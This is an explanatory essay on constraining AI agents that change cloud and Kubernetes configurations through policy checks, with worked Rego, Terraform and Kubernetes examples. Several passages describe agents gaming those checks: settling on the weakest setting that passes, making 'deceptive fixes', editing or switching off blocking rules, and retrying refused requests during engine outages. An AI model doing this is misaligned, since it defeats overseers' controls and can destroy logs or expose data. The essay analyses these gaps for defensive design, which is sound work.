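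The same method can compare a policy with an upper limit. The university could write a second policy that allows only the access it is willing to permit, such as reading files from its own network. Zelkova then checks whether the first policy grants any request that the second doesn't. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the first policy stays within the limit.

Programs that only look for suspicious text, such as a wildcard in the list of callers, are less reliable. Backes and colleagues show two policies for a message queue that both contain the wildcard and a condition naming one permitted source. The second policy differs only in the prefix "ForAllValues", which makes its condition true when a request names no source, so anybody can send messages to the queue. Zelkova marks only the second policy as public.

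In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it can't handle or the solver runs out of time. A firm that uses such a tool in its pipeline should treat "unknown" as a failed check, or a sufficiently complicated policy could get through.

### What AWS means by "public"

S3 Block Public Access is based on Zelkova, according to SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*. A solver needs an exact definition of "public", but customers may not be able to provide one. SoS-VO's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a summary of a talk about a related AWS service, lists getting users to specify correctness as one of the difficulties. Block Public Access therefore uses a fixed definition of "public" that requires no customer input.

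*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes how the check for public bucket policies works. The check first removes the parts of a policy that grant access only to particular trusted parties, such as a named AWS account. It then uses the solver to determine whether the remainder allows any request, in which case the policy is public.

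Internet addresses need different treatment, because one company may own millions of them. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at 16,777,216 addresses, the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns. In one example, three statements remain after the check removes the trusted account. One allows a user called Alice in from a block of 33,554,432 addresses, another allows Bob in from a different block of the same size, and a third denies half of Alice's block. The user names do not count as trusted, because AWS doesn't assign them. The policy still allows about 50 million addresses, which is over the limit, so it is public.

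Because counting addresses one by one would take too long, the program sorts them into groups that the policy treats identically, tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that get access. This took less than three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies.

An invariant against public access rules out only what its definition of "public" covers. Block Public Access treats a named AWS account as trusted even if the agent typed the wrong account number, so it would not stop the agent from sharing the customer records with that account. The firm's resource control policy does prevent this. Block Public Access also treats a policy that admits 16,777,216 IP addresses as non-public, even if none of them belong to the firm.

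### Several policies at once

A request to AWS often depends on several policies, and combining separate verdicts on each can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in one account that wants to read a bucket in another. The bucket's policy grants access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace. That policy alone doesn't grant Ace's request, but AWS allows it if a policy in Ace's own account passes the access on to Ace. A tool that required each policy to grant the request on its own would report that Ace has no access, and the firm would miss a way into the bucket.

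Barnett and colleagues modeled the whole decision process, using Zelkova for the individual policies. The model agreed with AWS's real code on all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of policies and requests they tested. The tests also revealed two unusual cases in which AWS's public documentation was incomplete. This is strong evidence for the model, but the proofs depend on the model also matching the code in untested cases.

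Amazon uses the model to check changes to its own SCPs before applying them. One check confirms that a new SCP doesn't permit anything that should stay forbidden, and another confirms that it doesn't remove permissions that applications need. For an agent that can propose policy changes, a check like this would be the inductive step. The pipeline would prove that the new set of policies still satisfies the invariant, and reject the change if it couldn't. When the paper appeared, the model was an internal service, and AWS was still building tools for customers on top of it.

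### Four facts about one open port

Zelkova can reason about everything in a policy, but some invariants depend on facts that no policy contains. Farris's rule that port 3389 on a Windows machine may never face the internet is an example. It fails only when four facts are true together, and AWS keeps them in different places:

| Fact | Where AWS keeps it | A change that can make it true |
|---|---|---|
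| The open port range includes 3389 | Security group | Widening the range |
| The rule admits any internet address | Security group | Widening the permitted addresses |
| The machine has a public address | The machine's network connection | Assigning a public address |
| A Windows machine uses the group | The machine and its list of groups | Attaching the group, or launching a new machine with it |

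Any of these changes can complete the violation, but only if the other three facts are already true. When an agent assigns a public address, its request doesn't include the firewall rules or the operating system, so no single SCP condition can express the invariant. A check that covered only the two routes Farris mentions, editing a group and attaching one, would miss this third.

Farris's automatic repair breaks the induction, because there is a moment, however short, at which the invariant is false.

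The firm can avoid the problem by forbidding every security group from opening port 3389 to the internet, whatever machine uses it. This rule is stricter but depends on fewer facts. It should rarely block legitimate work, since Farris can think of only one reason to expose the port, which is to run a decoy that attracts attackers. AWS's API call for opening a port has no condition for the port number, so an SCP can't block 3389 alone, and the firm needs two checks. An SCP lets only the pipeline's role edit security groups, and the pipeline rejects plans that open 3389. The agent must not be able to use that role for anything except an approved plan.

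A simpler solution is to put the Windows machines in an account where a declarative policy blocks all incoming traffic through internet gateways. Even if an agent then opens the port, attaches the security group and assigns a public address, the machine can't be reached from the internet through those gateways. Public web servers need a different account or an exclusion from the policy, and the firm has to keep Windows machines out of any excluded network.

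### Degradations that a firm can exclude

Each mechanism below can rule out one degradation if the firm has already fixed existing violations and the rule stays in force. The last column gives the further condition most likely to fail.

| Degradation | Mechanism | Condition it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The customer-data bucket becomes public | S3 Block Public Access for the whole organisation | No looser policy applies lower in the tree, and the exposure meets AWS's definition of "public" |
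| A stranger's account reads the customer records | Resource control policy that admits only the firm, its partner and AWS services | The bucket is in a member account and the partner's account number is correct |
| The agent stops or redirects the audit trail | SCP that reserves these actions for the logging team | The agent has no role in the management account and can't create or use the exempt role |
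| Someone shares a copy of a disk with the public | Declarative policy with the `block_all_sharing` option | No looser policy applies lower in the tree |
| Someone launches a virtual machine with version 1 of the metadata service | Declarative policy that requires version 2 | The policy covers every account in which the agent can launch machines |
| The agent connects a private network to the internet | SCP that lets only the network team attach gateways | The agent can't use the network team's role, and the SCP covers other services that give internet access |
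| A privileged container starts | Baseline level of Pod Security Admission | The agent can't change the namespace's label or write static pod files to a machine's disk |
| Someone outside cloud engineering, or outside the office, deletes imported encryption keys | Resource control policy with two separate denials | The keys are in a member account and the list of office addresses is up to date |
| Remote desktop on a Windows machine faces the internet | Declarative policy that blocks incoming traffic through internet gateways | No exclusion covers the machine's network |

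## What can still get worse while every check passes?

A rule that meets all its conditions still protects only the property it names. Suppose a change takes the firm's configuration from s to t. The check establishes that the invariant I holds in t, but t can be worse than s in a way that I doesn't mention:

```text
I(s) is true,  I(t) is true,  and t is less secure than s
```

This is a compliant degradation. It requires neither a mistake in the rule's code nor a route around the check.

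### Losing the margin above a minimum

The hypothetical firm keeps its customer portal's logs for 365 days, although its baseline requires only 90. An employee asks the agent to reduce storage costs, and the agent changes one number:

```hcl
resource "aws_cloudwatch_log_group" "portal" {
  name              = "/firm/portal"
  retention_in_days = 90    # previously 365
}
```

The rule tests whether the retention period is at least 90 days, so the change passes. CloudWatch, the AWS service that stores these logs, then deletes entries older than 90 days, and lengthening the period again doesn't restore them. If the firm learns in October of a break-in the previous March, it has no record of how the intruder got in.

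If the firm needs a year of logs, it should raise the minimum to 365. But one minimum usually covers many logs, and the firm may not want to pay for a year of debugging output from test servers. It could instead compare the new value with the old one. A Terraform plan contains the prior state as well as the planned changes, according to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, so a Rego rule can read both:

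```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_cloudwatch_log_group"
    old := days(rc.change.before.retention_in_days)
    new := days(rc.change.after.retention_in_days)
    new < old
    msg := sprintf("%s shortens log retention", [rc.address])
}

days(n) := n if n > 0
days(0) := 100000
```

The rule rejects the cut from 365 days to 90 because 90 is less than 365. Terraform uses 0 to mean "keep forever", so the `days` function replaces 0 with a very large number. Without this replacement, the rule would treat a change from 365 days to "forever" as a cut, and a change from "forever" to 90 days as an increase.

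A rule that compares old and new values can't check the creation or deletion of a log group, when one of the values is missing. Kubernetes rules have the same limit, because Kubernetes sets the old object to null on creation and the new object to null on deletion. For object types that a firm defines itself, the API server runs comparison rules only when both values exist, according to Google (2023). The firm therefore needs a second rule that sends every deletion of a log group to the logging team. That rule also applies when an agent reorganises a file and changes a log group's name in it, since Terraform may plan the change as one deletion and one creation.

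Kubernetes' *Enforce CRD Immutability with CEL Transition Rules* (2022) mentions other comparison rules, which prevent any change to a field or allow only additions to a list. An add-only list of log destinations would let an agent send logs somewhere new but not stop sending them to an existing destination.

The rule refuses every cut to the retention period, including justified ones. The firm's lawyers may want the portal's logs deleted after 180 days because they contain personal data, or an engineer may have typed 3650 instead of 365 and need to correct it. The logging team can approve such exceptions to the Rego rule. S3's object lock is stricter in compliance mode. Users can extend a file's retention period but not shorten it, and even the root user can't delete the file early.

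### Small losses that add up

Suppose that the firm monitors 1,000 hosts (servers that report suspicious activity to its security team), and that a rule refuses any change that removes more than 5% of them from monitoring. An agent that is tidying up old servers makes ten changes in a month, each just within the limit:

| Change | Monitored before | Removed | Monitored after | Limit of 5% per change | Limit of 5% below 1,000 |
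|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 950 | 47 | 903 | Passes | Refused |
| 5 | 816 | 40 | 776 | Passes | Refused |
| 10 | 634 | 31 | 603 | Passes | Refused |

The rule calculates its 5% from the current total, so each change leaves about 95% of the previous number, and n changes leave about 0.95ⁿ of the original. Ten changes leave about 60%, and the fourteenth takes the number below half.

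Open Policy Agent's tutorial *Terraform* gives each plan a "blast radius" score, in which deleting a server adds 10 points and deleting a group of automatically managed servers adds 100. A plan may go ahead only if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions. A plan that deletes twenty servers scores 200 and fails, but if the same deletions are split evenly across ten plans, every plan scores 20 and passes. The tutorial suggests using the score to approve routine changes automatically, in which case no person would review any of the ten.

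A fixed reference closes this gap. The firm records that it monitored 1,000 hosts at the start of the quarter, and the rule blocks any change that would leave fewer than 950 monitored. The second change in the table then fails.

The drawback is that somebody has to maintain the reference. If the firm retires 200 servers in a planned migration, the rule blocks the work after the first 50 until a person sets a new reference. If the firm grows to 2,000 hosts and nobody updates the reference, the rule permits the loss of 1,050. If an agent could reset the reference, the rule would again limit only the size of each change.

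The firm could avoid most of this upkeep by requiring that at least 95% of running hosts be monitored. A retired server then drops out of both the monitored count and the total. This rule needs a reliable list of running hosts, which AWS can supply for virtual machines. It also treats all hosts alike, so the unmonitored 5% could include the customer database. The firm should list critical hosts like that one by name in a separate rule.

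### Settings that are safe only apart

The agent sets up a website where managers can read sales reports:

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "reports" {
  associate_public_ip_address = true
  iam_instance_profile        = "customer-data-reader"
}
```

The first setting gives the machine a public address, which the firm allows because its web servers need one. The second lets programs on the machine read the customer-data bucket, which the firm allows because its reporting jobs need to. If one machine has both settings, an attacker may be able to use a flaw in the website to read the customer records. The bucket is private, so the invariant about public buckets still holds.

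The firm can add a rule against this pair of settings. HashiCorp's format lists every resource in the plan's own configuration, including unchanged ones, so the rule can match a new public address with a permission the machine already had. If another team defines the permission in separate files, the plan contains only the permission's name. Open Policy Agent suggests giving the engine Terraform's record of existing resources and data from AWS as extra input, which the firm has to keep up to date.

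Rules about combinations also multiply quickly, since fifty settings form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and nobody will review them all. It is more practical to forbid one setting in a risky pair wherever the other is likely to be. For example, the firm could allow the "customer-data-reader" role only in an account with no internet connection. The sales website would then need another way to get its figures, such as a nightly export without customer names.

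### Changes that nobody makes

The firm's cluster runs version 4.2 of its search database. The maker releases version 4.3 to fix a serious flaw, and the agent, which is responsible for updates, does nothing. The configuration still reads:

```yaml
containers:
- name: search
  image: registry.example.com/search:4.2
```

A version that passed every check when the agent submitted it can later become outdated, and no admission check runs then because there is no new request. A scheduled scan can report the old version, but a firm then depends on someone acting on the report.

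An omission can also occur within a change. Suppose a rule requires every backup to be encrypted, and the agent creates an orders database with no backup. The check passes because the rule is vacuously true when there are no backups. Deleting an unencrypted backup would even make a failing check pass. The firm can close this gap by requiring each database in a plan to have a backup schedule, but engineers then have to set up backups or ask for an exemption even for databases they need for only an afternoon.

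In some cases, the firm can make inaction safe. If a contractor's access ends after 30 days unless somebody renews it, a forgotten contractor loses access instead of keeping it. However, a contractor who is still working will occasionally be interrupted because somebody forgot to renew their access.

### Facts supplied by the proposer

Some rules rely on information that comes with the request. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested OPA rules on changes of the kind that AI agents propose. One of their rules refuses to delete a storage volume without a backup tag, and another refuses to delete a database table unless the request names a backup. In the firm's cluster, such a tag might look like this:

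```yaml
kind: PersistentVolumeClaim
metadata:
  name: orders-archive
  labels:
    backup: "done"
```

The agent may add this label because it started a backup last night and assumes the backup worked. If the backup failed, the rule still accepts the deletion, because it checks only whether the label is there.

The firm should get the fact from a system that the proposer can't write to, in this case the backup service. A webhook can query that service during admission, and a pipeline can fetch the fact from it before running OPA. An outage of the backup service will then block every deletion.

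A missing label can loosen a limit just as a wrong one can. In Kubernetes' example of copy limits, namespaces labeled "environment: test" have a limit of 3, and all others, including those with no environment label, have a limit of 100. If an agent omits the label from a test namespace, the looser limit applies. The firm can make the stricter limit the default and let only its platform team assign labels, but new production namespaces then have to wait for that team.

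### The only backup that can be restored

He and Yu describe an agent that has to keep a database's disks below 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95% and looks for files to delete. One folder has "active" in its name, which the agent takes to mean that the backups in it are still being made. The folder actually holds the only copies from which the firm could restore the database. The agent has permission to delete the files, and the command is valid. Deleting old backups is also routine work, so the disks would soon fill up if a rule blocked all such deletions.

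Whether this deletion is safe depends on the state of other backups. The firm could require another restorable backup, but it would have to define "restorable" in a way a program can test. He and Yu's sample request for a similar clean-up includes the condition "active-restores-exist", which counts the storage volumes labelled as backups. An agent could empty every volume without changing that count. A better test is whether the firm has successfully restored another copy within the past month. This requires regular trial restores, which take time and computing power.

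Even that test doesn't settle every case, because the configuration doesn't record the firm's legal duties. A court order may forbid the firm to delete a backup that has three good copies, and a customer's right to erasure may require it to delete the last one.

Rules can catch other mistakes without context, even some that seem to need it. In another of He and Yu's examples, an agent tries to fix a database's connection fault by opening the database to the whole internet. A rule can refuse this change without knowing about the fault, because the firm never wants its database open to the internet. The rule doesn't have to recognise the change as a disproportionate response, which He and Yu argue a policy engine can't do. Context matters when the same change is acceptable in some situations but not in others.

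He and Yu's experiment gives a rough idea of how often such cases get through. They generated 500 scenarios from templates, labelled them safe, unsafe or ambiguous, and tested their methods on 250 safe and 120 unsafe ones. The OPA rules approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes and refused 2.1% of the safe ones. The same researchers wrote the rules and chose the scenarios, which included hazards that depend on context, so the figures don't predict any firm's results. The 34.7% figure is also slightly odd, because OPA gives the same answer every time and so should have approved a whole number of the 120 unsafe changes. Approving 41 would give 34.2%, and approving 42 would give 35.0%.

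### Revising a change until the checks pass

When a check rejects a change, an agent usually edits the change and tries again. *ARPaCCino* (2025) presents an agent system that repeats this loop until the configuration conforms to policy. The loop ends at the first version that passes, whether or not it is the safest.

An agent's task can push it towards the weakest setting that passes. The log rule accepts 90, 180 and 365 days equally, but 90 is best for an agent trying to save storage costs. If the agent first tries 30 days and receives the message "minimum is 90", it will probably try 90 next. It has then followed both the employee's request and the rule, but the firm has lost nine months of logs.

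Revision can also damage settings that have nothing to do with the refusal. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied language models that repaired Terraform files over several rounds, using error messages from a scanner. In 3.3% to 13.8% of the runs, depending on how they counted, a check that had passed later failed. Most commonly, the model lost a security setting when it reorganised the file while fixing something else. The scanner found these losses because it had a check for each. If a model dropped a setting that no check covered, the run would still end in success. Agyekum and Santos suggest locking the settings that already pass and warning the model when it breaks one, but they haven't tested either idea.

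An agent may also misunderstand what a check is for. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V*, a model that had to encrypt a machine's disk removed the machine's public address instead, and the scanner still reported the unencrypted disk. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) studies repairs that do clear the warning but leave the underlying problem in place. It calls such a repair a "deceptive fix", a term it defines by the configuration alone and not by the model's aims. The models in the study received the text of the warning but no explanation of its purpose, so a firm could try stating the purpose in its refusal messages, such as "we need a year of logs to investigate break-ins".

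An agent that wanted to destroy evidence could submit the same change from 365 days to 90, with the same explanation about storage costs. The plan would be identical, so the rule would return the same answer. The comparison rule would stop the cut whatever the agent's motive. A careless agent finds gaps by accident, and many of those will do little harm, but a hostile agent could choose the most damaging ones. Error rates from experiments with well-meaning agents may therefore understate the risk.

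### Would tighter rules be enough?

Better rules can close some of these gaps more fully than others. They can largely prevent lost margins and accumulated losses, because the firm can state the outcome it wants as a number. They also work for labels, once the firm takes the facts from a better source. They help less with combinations, because there are too many to list, and with context, because the deciding fact may be somewhere a rule can't check, such as a lawyer's letter. A tighter rule doesn't prevent omissions, because there is no request to refuse when an agent fails to act.

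Tighter rules also block more legitimate work. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a week and five of them are harmful. Strict rules block all five, but also 5% of the others, about 50 changes. Ten out of every eleven blocks are mistakes. Engineers who see this every week will start to approve exceptions without reading them, and may approve the five harmful changes too.

Wrongly blocking a change can also make the firm less secure. Suppose the firm starts requiring every Deployment to name an owner, and an older Deployment doesn't. When the agent tries to install an urgent security update on it, the new rule blocks the whole change.

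Kubernetes has reduced this problem for object types that firms define themselves. Under the design in its *KEP-4008*, the API server doesn't refuse an update over a value that already broke the rule if the update leaves that value unchanged. This "ratcheting" lets a firm tighten a rule without blocking unrelated work, but old violations stay until someone fixes them. The design also has a gap that resembles the owner example. A rule that a field must be present applies to the object that contains the field, so any other edit to that object counts as a change, and the server still refuses the update.

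### What people and later checks can add

A human reviewer may know things that aren't in the request, such as that last night's backup failed or that the security team needs old logs to investigate a break-in from last spring. But a reviewer who sees only one change at a time can miss accumulated losses, just as the 5% rule does. The request should show the old and new values, the total removed this quarter and the date of the last successful restore.

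Review is slow, and reviewers can become careless. He and Yu assume, without measuring, that a request typically waits 12 minutes and that one in a hundred waits two hours or more. They also argue, plausibly but without testing it, that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour approve them carelessly. The firm should reserve review for a few kinds of change that rules handle badly, such as shorter retention, deleted backups and new reference numbers.

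He and Yu propose a panel of AI reviewers instead. The panel approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes in their test, and 8.4% in a simulation where all the reviewers made the same mistakes. The panel could reduce the number of cases that reach a person, but its answers can vary, so it can't guarantee that an invariant holds.

Detective controls can find gradual losses and omissions because they examine the current state and don't need a request to trigger them. A daily job could count the hosts that have reported in the past hour, list software with overdue patches and compare each log's retention with last quarter's. The daily count would probably raise an alarm after the second or third of the ten monitoring changes, and the firm could then reconnect the hosts.

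Detection comes too late for changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the last good backup. The firm can make some of these changes reversible by delaying them. When an agent deletes a backup, the system hides it but keeps it for 30 days, and only the backup team can remove it sooner. A program can enforce this rule regardless of why the agent deleted the backup, and people have a month to notice a mistake. The firm pays for an extra month of storage, and the backup team must handle urgent erasure requests by hand.

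## Who can write, exempt or switch off the rules?

A 30-day hold on deleted backups is useless if the agent can set the hold to zero days. Every other invariant also depends on controlling who can change its definition.

An agent can weaken a rule without editing its text. It could add its own role to a list of exemptions, switch the rule from "deny" to "warn", delete the pipeline step that calls OPA, or stop the policy engine. Even without bad intent, an agent asked to get a blocked deployment working could finish the task by editing the rule that blocks it, if it has permission to do so.

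The hypothetical firm should therefore let the agent change infrastructure but require the security team to approve changes to the rules, their supporting data, the exemptions and the pipeline itself. The agent may still propose rule changes, which can be useful because it sees which harmless work the rules block. But the pipeline has to load the rules from the security team's approved version. If it loaded them from the agent's branch, the agent could submit a looser rule together with a change that the old rule would have blocked, and both would pass.

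This separation is fairly easy in AWS because the firm manages SCPs from the management account, where its agent has no role. It was much harder in Kubernetes until 2026.

### Policies that could not protect themselves

Kubernetes stores an admission policy as an object in its API, like a pod or a Deployment, so anyone with enough permissions can delete it with an ordinary request. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server doesn't apply API-based policies and webhooks to requests that change policies and webhook configurations. An agent with administrator rights could therefore delete a policy that blocks privileged containers, and no other API-based policy could stop it.

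Kubernetes works this way because nobody could use the API to repair a faulty webhook that rejected changes to its own configuration. The firm can withhold permission to delete policies, but it can't override a broad grant that somebody has already made, because Kubernetes' standard permission system lacks the explicit "deny" that AWS has. *KEP-5793*, the design document for the new Kubernetes feature, rejects adding one because it would require a major redesign and still leave a second gap open.

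The second gap occurs at cluster start, because a new cluster has no policies until somebody creates them and the API server loads them. If the agent's pipeline starts deploying as soon as the server responds, it can create a privileged container before the policies take effect, and that container keeps running afterward. The gap can also appear when a firm recovers a cluster after etcd, the database that holds the policies, fails.

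### Rules on the API server's disk

Manifest-based admission control in Kubernetes loads policies and webhook configurations from files on the API server's disk, in a directory that an administrator names in the server's start-up configuration. The server reads the files before it accepts any requests, and doesn't need etcd to do so. Nobody can see or change these policies through the API. Their names must end in `.static.k8s.io`, a suffix the server reserves for them, so engineers can tell from the logs which refusals came from these policies.

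Policies on disk can also check requests that change other policies. Kubernetes' example protects any policy or webhook configuration with the label "protected". When someone tries to update or delete one, the request succeeds only if at least one of these statements is true:

```text
    the stored object has no labels
or  it has no "protected" label
or  its "protected" label is not "true"
```

If the agent tries to delete the labelled policy against privileged containers, all three statements are false and the server refuses. The agent can't remove the label first, because that is also an update and the rule checks the stored version. If the protecting rule is faulty, an engineer can repair it by editing the file, without going through the API.

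The example covers policies but not the objects that supply their parameters, so if a policy takes its limit from a parameter object, the agent could raise the limit there. It also protects a webhook's configuration but not the program behind the webhook. An agent that can reduce Gatekeeper to zero running copies can stop its checks without changing the configuration. A firm that copies the example therefore needs further rules for the parameter objects and for the namespace where Gatekeeper runs.

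The files have to work without any help from the cluster, which restricts what they can contain:

- A policy on disk can't take parameters from other objects, so an administrator has to write a limit such as "3 copies" into the file.
- A webhook on disk must have a fixed web address. It can't refer to a service inside the cluster, because the cluster's network may not be running yet.
- A binding can apply only a policy from the same set of files.

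A cluster with several API servers needs the same policy files on each one, and Kubernetes doesn't copy them between servers. If one server has an old file, an agent's request may pass or fail depending on which server receives it. Each server publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its files, so administrators can detect a difference. Users can't list the policies that apply to them, which makes a refusal harder to investigate.

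Whoever can write to the disk now controls the rule. This could still be the agent, for example if it runs the tool that configures the firm's servers. The Kubernetes project mentions ConfigMaps, API objects that hold settings, as one way to deliver the files, but anyone who can edit that ConfigMap can then change the policy through an API. A firm that rents its cluster from a cloud provider usually can't access the API server's disk, so it can use the feature only if the provider offers it.

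The idea was proposed in April 2020 for webhooks only, and the current design added CEL policies in January 2026. The feature arrived in Kubernetes 1.36 as an alpha, which is off by default, and moved to beta in version 1.37, released in August 2026. According to the design document, the beta should be on by default, but nothing changes in a cluster until an administrator supplies files. The plan also requires feedback from at least two production users and two releases of stable use in production before Kubernetes declares the feature stable.

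### Exemptions

The example policy against privileged containers exempts the `kube-system` namespace. Some of Kubernetes' own components, such as the software that connects the cluster's network, need more access to the machine than an ordinary program does. If a rule blocked them, the cluster could stop working, and so could the tools an engineer would use to repair it. But an agent that is allowed to create pods in `kube-system` can run a privileged container there. To prevent this, the firm has to use ordinary permissions to let only the platform team create pods in that namespace.

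Kubernetes also has some built-in exemptions. A webhook that rejected requests to check whether a token is valid or whether a user may perform an action could lock everyone out of the cluster. CEL policies already skip these requests. The design document plans for webhooks to skip them too from version 1.37, with a setting that restores the old behaviour for about a year. A firm that uses a webhook to monitor these requests should check its webhook rules before upgrading, because the webhook would stop receiving them.

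Emergency roles exist for a similar reason. If a faulty SCP stops the network team from repairing a broken connection, somebody must be able to bypass it. The agent should not be able to use these roles. Their credentials should expire within hours, and every use should alert someone who wasn't involved.

Most exemptions are less dramatic. Suppose that a supplier needs two weeks of remote access to an old mail server, from addresses that keep changing. The security team could record an exemption in OPA's supporting data:

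```json
{ "exemptions": [{
    "rule": "remote_admin",
    "resource": "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.mail",
    "owner": "network-team",
    "reason": "Supplier is moving the mail server",
    "expires": "2026-11-30T18:00:00Z"
}] }
```

The firm then adds the line `not exempt(rc.address)` to its rule for remote administration ports, and defines what counts as exempt:

```rego
exempt(address) if {
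    some e in data.exemptions
    e.rule == "remote_admin"
    e.resource == address
    e.owner != ""
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

Because of how Rego treats missing fields, an exemption without an owner or an expiry date doesn't apply, and the rule blocks the change. The owner is the team that has to justify a renewal. Exemptions without one tend to stay in place because nobody knows whether they are still needed.

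The record exempts a resource by name, so the agent could edit that resource to open port 3389 as well as port 22. Adding the port to the record would prevent this. The port also stays open after the exemption expires, because OPA runs only when someone submits a plan. A daily job should list expired exemptions and anything still open because of them. The pipeline should also log every change that an exemption lets through. Otherwise the log shows the same pass for a safe change and an exempt one.

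### When a check can't run

A policy engine can crash, or the network between it and the API server can fail. The firm has to decide in advance whether the check will then refuse all changes ("fail closed") or let them all through ("fail open"). In Kubernetes, the administrator chooses by setting a policy's or webhook's `failurePolicy` to `Fail` or `Ignore`.

A webhook that fails open stops enforcing the invariant whenever it is unavailable. If it is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, its rules go unenforced for nearly nine hours. An agent that retries a refused request every few minutes may eventually send it during an outage, without knowing that anything has changed. If the agent can also overload or stop the webhook, it can cause the outage itself.

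Failing closed risks an outage. Running programs continue, but when a machine breaks down, the cluster has to create replacement pods elsewhere, and a webhook that fails closed will block them. It can also block its own recovery if the cluster needs the webhook's approval to start the webhook's pods, so administrators usually exempt the policy engine's namespace.

Kubernetes recommends setting a webhook's failure policy to "Ignore" while a firm first introduces it. For an invariant, the firm should then switch to "Fail" and run at least two copies of the engine. If a CEL policy can express the rule, the firm can use one instead, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a webhook being available.

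The API server combines both approaches for policy files. If a file is invalid at start-up, the server doesn't start, because running without the expected rules would be worse. If someone saves an invalid file later, the server logs the error and keeps using the last valid version, which is usually much safer than having no rules. However, an urgent correction to a rule may never take effect, so somebody has to watch for failed reloads.

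### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

In 2025, a fault in a policy check disrupted Google's cloud for hours. The check was part of Service Control, which determines whether each request to Google's APIs is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reprints Google's full incident report.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It rolled out the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. On 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time, someone at Google inserted a policy change with blank fields, and Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

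Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used an existing switch to turn off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in the largest ones so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

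Service Control had in effect failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior for the new check. Customers' requests returned error 503 (service unavailable). Resources already running were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *one policy every region*, but customers couldn't reliably change them.

Google decided to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers use too much for a few hours. It would be dangerous for authorisation, where failing open could let a stranger read a customer's data. The published commitment doesn't distinguish between quotas and authorisation. Google had already left a similar choice to the services that call Service Control. Google Cloud's *问题排查*, the Chinese edition of a troubleshooting guide, advises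 that a server that can't reach Service Control may either ignore the error or return a 503.

Google also promised to roll out such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. Security rules need the same gradual rollout, because a mistake in an SCP attached at the root can block work across the whole firm. The firm should attach a new SCP to a test account first, then to one OU at a time.

### Rules that language models write

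Rego is hard to learn and access policies are easy to get wrong, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In *ARPaCCino*, the same agent writes the rules and edits the infrastructure, two jobs that the firm wants to separate. The model first turns a sentence into a Rego rule, with documentation to consult. OPA checks the rule's syntax, and an outside expert accepts or rejects its meaning. The agent then tests a Terraform plan against the approved rule. If the plan fails, the expected workflow has the agent revise the Terraform file and never the rule, so it can't pass by weakening the rule.

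The researchers at the University of Calabria tested five policy sentences of increasing difficulty on one fixed infrastructure. They compared the full system with two baselines: the model alone, and the model with documentation but no tools. The figures show how many of the five rules were correct in both syntax and meaning:

| Model | Alone | With documentation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
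| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two weaker models failed on syntax every time until they could run OPA and correct their errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, needed no such help. The test used only five sentences, too few to estimate an error rate, and the full system, unlike the baselines, had an expert to reject wrong rules. GPT-4o was also worse at repairing Terraform files than at writing rules, and changed only one of the three files that needed repair.

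*ARPaCCino*'s sample rule shows why a rule's meaning needs checking. It is supposed to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores, but it refuses machines with a different number only if they are in the plan's main module. Terraform lists machines from nested modules in another part of the plan, so an eight-core machine in a nested module would pass. The rule also doesn't refuse a machine whose file leaves out the number of cores.

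Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, studied how to repair existing AWS access policies. They collected 282 faulty policies from a public help forum and generated lists of requests that each policy should allow or deny. In the baseline, a small model, CodeLlama-7B, received the policy and its list of requests. CloudFix also gave the model a report on which statement caused each error. To produce the report, an SMT solver tests each "allow" statement by itself to see whether it permits a forbidden request. When the policy wrongly denies a request, the solver looks for a "deny" statement that blocks it, and if there is none, the policy lacks an "allow" statement. The model had up to five attempts, and the solver checked each one.

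| Requests per policy | Fully repaired by the baseline | Fully repaired by CloudFix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The model did much better on short lists of requests when it had the report, but it still did very poorly on lists of 50. Three other small models did much worse at 30 requests, fully repairing between 6.7% and 13.8% of the policies. Hall and colleagues didn't test large models, partly because they wanted to show that firms could repair policies without sending them to an outside company. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

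In partial repairs, the model sometimes left out explicit "deny" statements. In worse ones, it dropped a condition that limited access to certain internet addresses, or replaced the real user with an invented account. All of these errors can widen access. If no attempt succeeds completely, CloudFix returns the one that handled the most requests correctly, counting a wrongly allowed request the same as a wrongly refused one. A policy that gets 49 of 50 requests right could still let a stranger read the customer records, so the firm should reject any repair that allows even one forbidden request.

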